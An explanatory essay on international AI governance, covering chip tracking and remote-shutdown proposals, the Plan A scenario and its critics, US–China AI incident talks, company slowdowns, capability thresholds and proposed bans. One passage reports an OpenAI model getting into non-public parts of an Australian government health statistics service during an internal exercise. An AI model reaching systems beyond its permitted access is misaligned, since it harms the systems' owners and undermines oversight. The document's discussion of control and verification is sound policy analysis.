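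IFP was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They feared what would happen if AI took over most AI research. IFP thinks there is real evidence for such a shift, but that nobody knows how much it would speed up progress. It recommends preparing measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small.

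The same IFP report recommends tighter controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, to give the United States more time and leverage. But a government cut off from American chips has more reason to smuggle them, which would keep them off a register, and it may also doubt that the United States wants an agreement. A supporter of the controls could answer that China would see no need for a deal if it expected to catch up.

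### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Some of them earlier wrote *AI 2027*, which predicted that the race between AI companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Plan A, their recommended alternative, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

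*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the chip rules. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and nobody could resell chips without permission. Data centres would need strong protection against hackers, and those that trained AI would have to publish basic information about what they were doing. Eventually the chips would run software that let either China or the United States halt them at any time.

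The AI Futures Project calls this last arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". If one country broke the deal, the other could shut down both countries' AI, so neither would gain by cheating. Because the research was public, foreign experts could also see a dangerous experiment coming and object before it finished.

A short news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), says that the plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips, that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and that untrackable compute would not become feasible for about ten years. Even at that rate, a lot of hardware would be untracked. If 1.5 per cent of the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho projected for American companies were missing, somebody could have about 400,000. Used together as in Berg and Ho's national project, those chips could complete a training run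 about ten times as large as any completed by mid-2025.

In practice the missing chips would have many owners, and gathering them in one place would make them easier to find. A secret project would also have only about one sixty-sixth as much compute as the declared ones. Tracking 98.5 per cent of chips could therefore keep cheats well behind without stopping them altogether. But that figure doesn't measure the chance of catching a cheat in time, which was what mattered in the detection game. A country could hide 1.5 per cent of its chips for years, or inspectors could find them in a week.

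*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, argues that Plan A explains how the United States and China could punish each other but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators disagree. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, and after they bargain, threaten and yell, Xi gives way. The reviewer thinks neither government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what rules would come before the shutdown.

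The review also compares the threat with nuclear deterrence, which relies on radar that can show both sides whether anyone has launched a missile. No sign of a dangerous AI project would be as clear. Experts would disagree, and a government might shut down the chips for another reason, for example because its own economy depended on them less.

In a reply below the review, someone from the Plan A side accepted that the plan lacked a decision procedure and invited better ideas. They argued that letting countries muddle through with full information would still be better than racing in secret. That is probably true if both countries are already in the deal, but it does less to explain why they would join, which was the reviewer's main point.

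The reviewer also doubts that China would want the deal. The scenario assumes that China will be far enough behind in 2029 to fear being overpowered. The reviewer puts the American lead at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow, or whether Chinese leaders would see a larger lead as a threat. According to the reply, China would indeed have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but the United States would have more.

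Surveillance is another serious objection. To check what the chips are doing, governments would need access to data-centre traffic at a time when much of the economy would depend on AI. According to the reviewer, Plan A guarantees private use on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allows up to 100 billion to run without any privacy guarantee, a ratio of one to a million. According to the reply, the plan would still work with far more private use, and governments could spy at least as easily under most alternatives, where fewer companies would control the technology and the public would see less of it.

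With enough money, engineers could develop the tracking devices and shutdown software, perhaps in one to two years. Each government would still have to let its main rival inspect its data centres and switch them off. For the nuclear test ban, governments gave that kind of consent about 25 years after the technology became available.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the two governments are at a much earlier stage. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). They had also held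 separate AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi approved the idea at a summit in Washington a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting due by November. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

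Neither government said what would count as an incident. By mid-November, neither had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials there could easily have suspected the American government.

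Bessent had larger hopes for the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told an audience in New York beforehand that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

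China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for better communication about safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions an exchange of testing methods. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

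Even if both leaders meant what Bessent reported, neither could check that the other was keeping to it. A country can change a weapon's software to remove human control without changing anything an inspector or a satellite would see. The incident channel is more useful, because a warning can prevent a misunderstanding even between governments that distrust each other. The hotline between Washington and Moscow did the same job during the Cold War, but it did not limit either side's weapons.

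Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that the US and China both wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that they valued AI too much as a means of competing with each other to take aggressive action together (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. A jointly tested data centre could do for AI what the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 did for nuclear tests, if each side let the other's engineers try to cheat the verification.

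### Limits that companies set for themselves

Some AI companies have begun to discuss limits without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI was also holding back some development. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

IFP counts both men among several AI executives who have publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of development. IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous and setting a threshold for each. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives for companies to move chips and staff into new applications or safety research.

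A limit on how capable models may become would also need a measure of capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and a limit could be a single number.

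But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding, which can make it much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still build a much more dangerous model.

Designing a better measure is a technical problem that a research programme could help with. But a company that reported its own score would have a reason to make it look better than it is, and the United Nations brief warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Chinese developers would also have to join, or American companies would be limiting themselves while their rivals caught up. In the United States, competitors that agree to hold back their products may also face antitrust claims.

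### Prohibition, or keeping options open

Others think neither limits nor joint projects go far enough. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), Andrea Miotti, who helped design MAGIC three years earlier, calls on governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning.

A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets out how a ban might work. Article VII would let data centres keep running so people could still use existing AI, while an international agency checked that nobody was using the chips for dangerous work. The commentary also considers destroying chips or ending their production. That would lengthen the "breakout time", the period between when a group decides to build a superintelligence and when it succeeds, giving other countries longer to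 react.

A ban avoids some of the problems of a joint project. Nobody would have to share control of a superintelligence, because none would be built. Violations could also be easier to recognise, since any very large training run would break the rules whatever its stated purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report applied the same reasoning to uranium mines. But if everyone else has stopped, a government that cheats successfully may gain a larger advantage, so a ban needs at least as much verification as a slower race does. A ban also means giving up the medical and economic benefits that more advanced AI might bring, which governments that doubt the danger will be reluctant to do.

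RAND, whose economists drew lessons from the bomb project's parallel research, advised the United States in 2026 to keep its options open. Work on verification fits that advice well because the same devices could help enforce a ban, a joint monopoly, a limit on training or Plan A. The United States could also use some of them to find smuggled chips if no agreement followed.

But waiting also has drawbacks. A register of chips is easiest to set up while a few factories make nearly all of them, and each year of unrecorded sales adds chips that inspectors would have to find later. IFP's consortium could begin work on the devices without China, but recording the chips already in Chinese data centres would require Beijing's permission.
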